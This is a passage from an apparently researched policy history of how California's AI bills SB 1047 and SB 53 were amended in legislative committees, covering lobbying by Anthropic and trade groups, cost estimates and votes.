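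Still, the committee passed a bill creating a new agency on reparations the same morning, so it did not reject every bill that created a new office. Saving money also does not explain the change to "reasonable care" or the $10 million fine-tuning threshold. A few amendments may have added costs. The amended bill kept the board that was to oversee the division and expanded it from five members to nine, and it now required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors.

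Anthropic's letter better explains much of the wording. It had proposed the $10 million figure, linking a safety plan to reasonable care, and having the Government Operations Agency adjust the computing threshold, all of which appear in the amendments. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not everything it asked for.

But Anthropic had not asked for all of the changes. Wicks announced changes on three subjects, and Anthropic's letter did not discuss two of them, audits and CalCompute. The amendments moved CalCompute to the University of California. Other critics had also objected to the division and to criminal penalties. Calvin credited start-ups and larger companies with getting the pricing rules removed. A news report, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, named OpenAI, Meta and Google among the critics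 whom Wiener hoped to appease.

The wider opposition probably gave Wiener a reason to compromise, and Anthropic gave him language he could use. The venture investors and Meta gave him little to use in a deal. The investors had offered to work with Wicks but proposed no amendments, and Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the week before the hearing that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

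Wiener's own strategy fits this account. He had been amending the bill since the spring, and he agreed to the latest changes before the committee voted. His press release played down the concessions. He said the bill could do without the division because the Attorney General had always been the one to enforce it. He also said civil penalties would deter lying to the government well enough without a perjury charge, which he said opponents had misrepresented. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought some of the changes might make passage more likely. It is not known whether Wicks would have held the bill without the changes.

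### Who was satisfied

The amendments mostly did not satisfy the bill's opponents. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which Fei-Fei Li co-directs, dismissed them as "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He said they appeased a couple of leading companies but did little for universities or open-source developers.

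The fine-tuning threshold freed anyone spending less than $10 million on modifying a model from a developer's duties. But thezvi explained that the company that had released the original model remained responsible for these smaller modifications, and could face penalties if its own lack of reasonable care had materially enabled a catastrophe. This was the part of the bill that mattered to Meta, whose Llama 3 models people had already downloaded 20 million times. The amendments softened it but did not remove it. Meta declined to discuss the amendments with the newspaper.

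On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill, which he placed "halfway" between Anthropic's version and the original. Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei still worried that the rules for auditors could bring back the prescriptive enforcement that Anthropic had opposed, and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred. He thought the burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

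Wiener had made substantial concessions without getting the formal support that Anthropic, a leading developer, had offered for the full list. Anthropic instead sent a cautious endorsement to the governor, who already had the House members' request for a veto. Amodei also blamed the bill's proponents for some of the hostility it had attracted, saying they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

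## SB 53 in the two Appropriations committees, 2025

### The narrow bill in the Senate

The version of SB 53 that Senate Appropriations considered in spring 2025 imposed few requirements on AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes a bill that created a consortium to plan CalCompute and protected whistleblowers who reported "critical risks" from certain large models. The bill also required developers to give whistleblowers a way to report anonymously. Both Senate policy committees passed it 13–0.

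On 21 April Caballero again asked witnesses in Senate Appropriations to speak only about cost. The CalMatters transcript shows that nobody came forward when she called for supporters of SB 53 and then for opponents. The committee voted 6–0 to put the bill on the suspense file, according to its *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results Apr 21, 2025* (2025).

Even SB 53's sponsors did not speak, although supporters of other bills did. So many people came for SB 509, a bill on training to counter transnational repression, that the secretary called them to the microphone row by row. One of them followed Caballero's request and argued that preventing such repression would save the state the cost of investigating and prosecuting it.

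Nobody could yet estimate the largest possible cost of SB 53, that of building and maintaining CalCompute. The March text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), left that estimate to the consortium. The Government Operations Agency later priced the consortium's planning work at $2.5 million. If that figure is a fair guide to the spring version, the consortium alone would have put the bill far over the Senate's $50,000 threshold.

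On 23 May the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 6–0 to pass SB 53 as amended. Its *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results May 23, 2025* (2025) does not describe the amendments. Kelly Seyarto, the Republican vice chair, voted yes. In April he had voted against a $1.2 million payment for the state's legal settlements because of the expense to taxpayers, so he presumably did not think SB 53 was too expensive.

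The California Chamber of Commerce does not seem to have considered SB 53 a priority at this point. On 28 May, it published a recap of the committee's decisions on the Chamber's top-priority bills. It criticised three other bills by Wiener, and bills on automated decisions at work and pricing algorithms, but did not mention SB 53. The full Senate passed SB 53 the same day by 37 to 0, with three senators not voting.

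### The July enlargement

SB 53 became a much larger bill in two steps, both after it had passed the Senate. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its 16 July hearing, describes both steps.

On 8 July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require developers above the 10²⁶ computing threshold to publish a safety and security protocol, and a transparency report with each new model. The amendments also required these developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days, and allowed the Attorney General to change the definition of a large developer by regulation.

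The privacy committee proposed the amendments that made up the second step, and Wiener told its members that he accepted them, according to CalMatters. The amendments exempted companies with revenue below $100 million a year and added penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created serious danger. They also required annual audits from 2030, in which an independent auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge this. The auditor would then send the Attorney General a summary.

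Wiener said he enlarged the bill because of the final report of Newsom's expert group, whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047. The report came out on 17 June, about three weeks after the Senate vote, which fits his explanation. He could have acted sooner, because the experts had released a draft for comment by March, but that is not evidence that he held the new provisions back to keep them away from Senate Appropriations. The provisions still had to pass a fiscal committee in the Assembly.

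Because of the order of events, Senate Appropriations never estimated the cost of the safety protocols, incident reports or audits, and opponents had no chance to ask it to hold or amend them. Assembly Appropriations was the only fiscal committee to consider the most disputed provisions.

The expert report supported the audits less than the privacy committee's staff implied. The experts had recommended third-party risk assessment, in which outsiders examine the models themselves, while the bill's auditors would mainly check whether a company had kept its promises. Staff argued that companies should not assess themselves, just as students should not grade their own exams. They acknowledged complaints that the auditing industry was immature but said that waiting until 2030 to require audits would give it time to grow.

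### What each side argued

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups took an "oppose unless amended" position and wrote to Wiener about the 8 July text. They called their comments initial views because the amendments were complex. Their tone was friendlier than in 2024. They welcomed the bill's emphasis on transparency and said they expected further amendments could resolve their concerns.

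Their main objection, as with SB 1047, was that a developer's size is a poor measure of danger. This time they could cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that they said had matched much larger developers, and the state's own experts, who thought computing thresholds worked best as an initial filter. They also argued that publishing cybersecurity practices in detail would be like a bank posting the location of its security cameras online.

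Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. It said that "catastrophic risk" was too vague and that planning for speculative misuse would burden start-ups. It also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the 8 July text had no such threshold and covered developers based on computing power alone. The committee then added a $100 million threshold based on revenue.

The sponsors presented the bill as a way to put the expert report into law, but conceded that the report did not endorse any specific legislation. The Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill's main provisions to passages in the report. They argued that the bill would cost large companies little, because those companies already did most of what it required, and would cost small companies nothing. Because both sides quoted the same report, the trade groups had more difficulty dismissing the bill,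 and the sponsors had more difficulty defending a threshold based on computing power.

On 7 August, supporters wrote to the fiscal committee. Encode's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a joint letter to Wicks, supports the 17 July version of the bill, which included the audits.

### What the larger bill would cost

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis for a hearing on 20 August, reports that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in 2025–26 and $2 million a year after that. This would pay for eight staff and outside consultants to handle incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. The department said it could not absorb the cost and would need extra money.

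The other large figure was $2.5 million for planning CalCompute. The Government Operations Agency could not break it down, and staff seem to have had some doubts about it, since they put the cost at "possibly" between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions. The CalCompute provisions would take effect only if the Legislature funded them, so passing the bill did not commit the state to spending the money.

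The remaining costs were open-ended. The University of California might have to run CalCompute, though it could accept donations for the project. The Labor Commissioner would have to enforce the whistleblower rules, and the courts would hear the resulting cases at a cost of about $1,000 per courtroom hour.

The known costs were far above the Assembly's $150,000 threshold but small compared with the "tens of millions" that the Chamber's coalition had predicted for SB 1047. SB 53 created no new regulator for the state to fund. Opponents had a weaker fiscal argument against it than against SB 1047, and none of the July objections that the privacy committee's staff reproduced concerned the state's budget.

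In the same analysis, committee staff named the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and TechNet as opponents. They described the supporters as groups that favour greater regulation of the AI industry. They named no AI company on either side.

### The suspense hearing of 29 August

Wicks announced that SB 53 would pass "as amended to strike the third party audit requirement" and to raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The audit requirement had been in the bill for six weeks. The Republicans on the committee did not vote.

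The committee sent 190 of its 261 bills, or 73 per cent, to the floor that day. The bills it held included SB 69, which would have created an AI programme in the Department of Justice. SB 53 also gave that department new work.

Saving money is a poor explanation for dropping the audits. Developers would have hired the auditors, and the first audits were more than four years away. The state would have saved only the work of reading the audit summaries, reporting on them and penalising bad auditors. Raising the revenue threshold might have reduced the number of companies to supervise, but staff had not estimated a cost per company.

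Wicks's wording suggests that the changes came from the committee. That morning she described the amendments to four of Wiener's other bills as the author's, as she had with SB 1047 a year earlier, but she did not do so for SB 53. Her phrase for SB 53, "as amended," does not establish who wrote the changes or whether Wiener had agreed to them.

The privacy committee held another hearing on 11 September. Its analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of the audits among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but does not name the opponents. The July letters do not show who they were either, because the trade groups were writing about a text that did not yet contain audits.

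It is also unclear where the higher revenue threshold came from. Privacy committee staff had noted that Anthropic used the $100 million figure in a transparency proposal it published on 7 July. The new threshold was five times higher, so it was not simply taken from Anthropic's proposal. It also does not follow from the Chamber coalition's letter, in which the coalition complained that the bill already focused too much on size and would miss dangerous models from small companies. Some of the coalition's members may still have welcomed a change that exempted more developers.

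### The changes that followed

By 5 September the bill had changed in many more ways than Wicks had announced. The table compares the coalition's main July requests with the new text.

| What the Chamber's coalition wanted | The bill on 5 September |
|---|---|
| Judge models by risk instead of developer size | Computing threshold stays, with a higher revenue threshold for the heaviest duties |
| Stop the Attorney General from redefining who is covered | Power removed; the Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature |
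| Merge overlapping definitions of risk | "Dangerous capability" becomes part of "catastrophic risk" |
| Exclude publicly available data and harms to which a model did not materially contribute | Both largely excluded |
| Exclude blackmail and theft by deception | Extortion and theft by false pretences stay |
| Replace the new transparency report with existing documents such as model cards | Report stays, but developers can include it in a model card |
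| Penalise false statements only if intentional, or at least reckless | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Allow more flexibility than a 15-day deadline for incident reports | Deadline stays, but developers can amend a report later |
| Define contractors as "covered persons" instead of employees | Contractors lose the whistleblower protections |

The coalition got much of what it wanted on definitions and paperwork, but the bill still regulated by size, which was the coalition's central objection. The bill also went further than the coalition had proposed by removing protections for contractors. The coalition had objected to calling them employees and suggested another term that would still have protected them.

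These matches are good evidence that the trade groups influenced the bill, particularly because the privacy committee's staff said many of the changes addressed opponents' concerns. They are weaker evidence that the groups influenced Assembly Appropriations. Wicks gave only the two changes in her summary of SB 53, without the "among other changes" she added for several other bills, so the rest may well have come from negotiations in the week after the hearing.

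Supporters lost other provisions in those amendments. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of publishing their assessments of risks from models they used internally, developers would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Outside scrutiny was weaker without the audits, but large developers still had to disclose how far third-party evaluators had been involved in assessing a model.

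Anthropic's formal support appears in the committee records only after the fiscal stage. The company is missing from the register of 16 July and from the list of supporters in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which staff verified on 9 September. The privacy committee named it as a supporter two days later. By 9 September, the Senate analysis had added the state's main labour federation and the California Democratic Party as supporters, and the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association as opponents.

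The Assembly passed the bill 45–7, and eight senators then voted against accepting the Assembly's changes. At least five of those eight must have supported the narrow version in May, when no senator opposed it and only three did not vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office nevertheless described the Legislature's approval as bipartisan.

The cost estimate in the Senate's floor analysis was out of date by then. Staff had copied it from Assembly Appropriations, so it still included the Department of Justice's costs for receiving and reviewing incident reports. The September amendments had given that job to the Office of Emergency Services, and the analysis did not estimate that office's costs.
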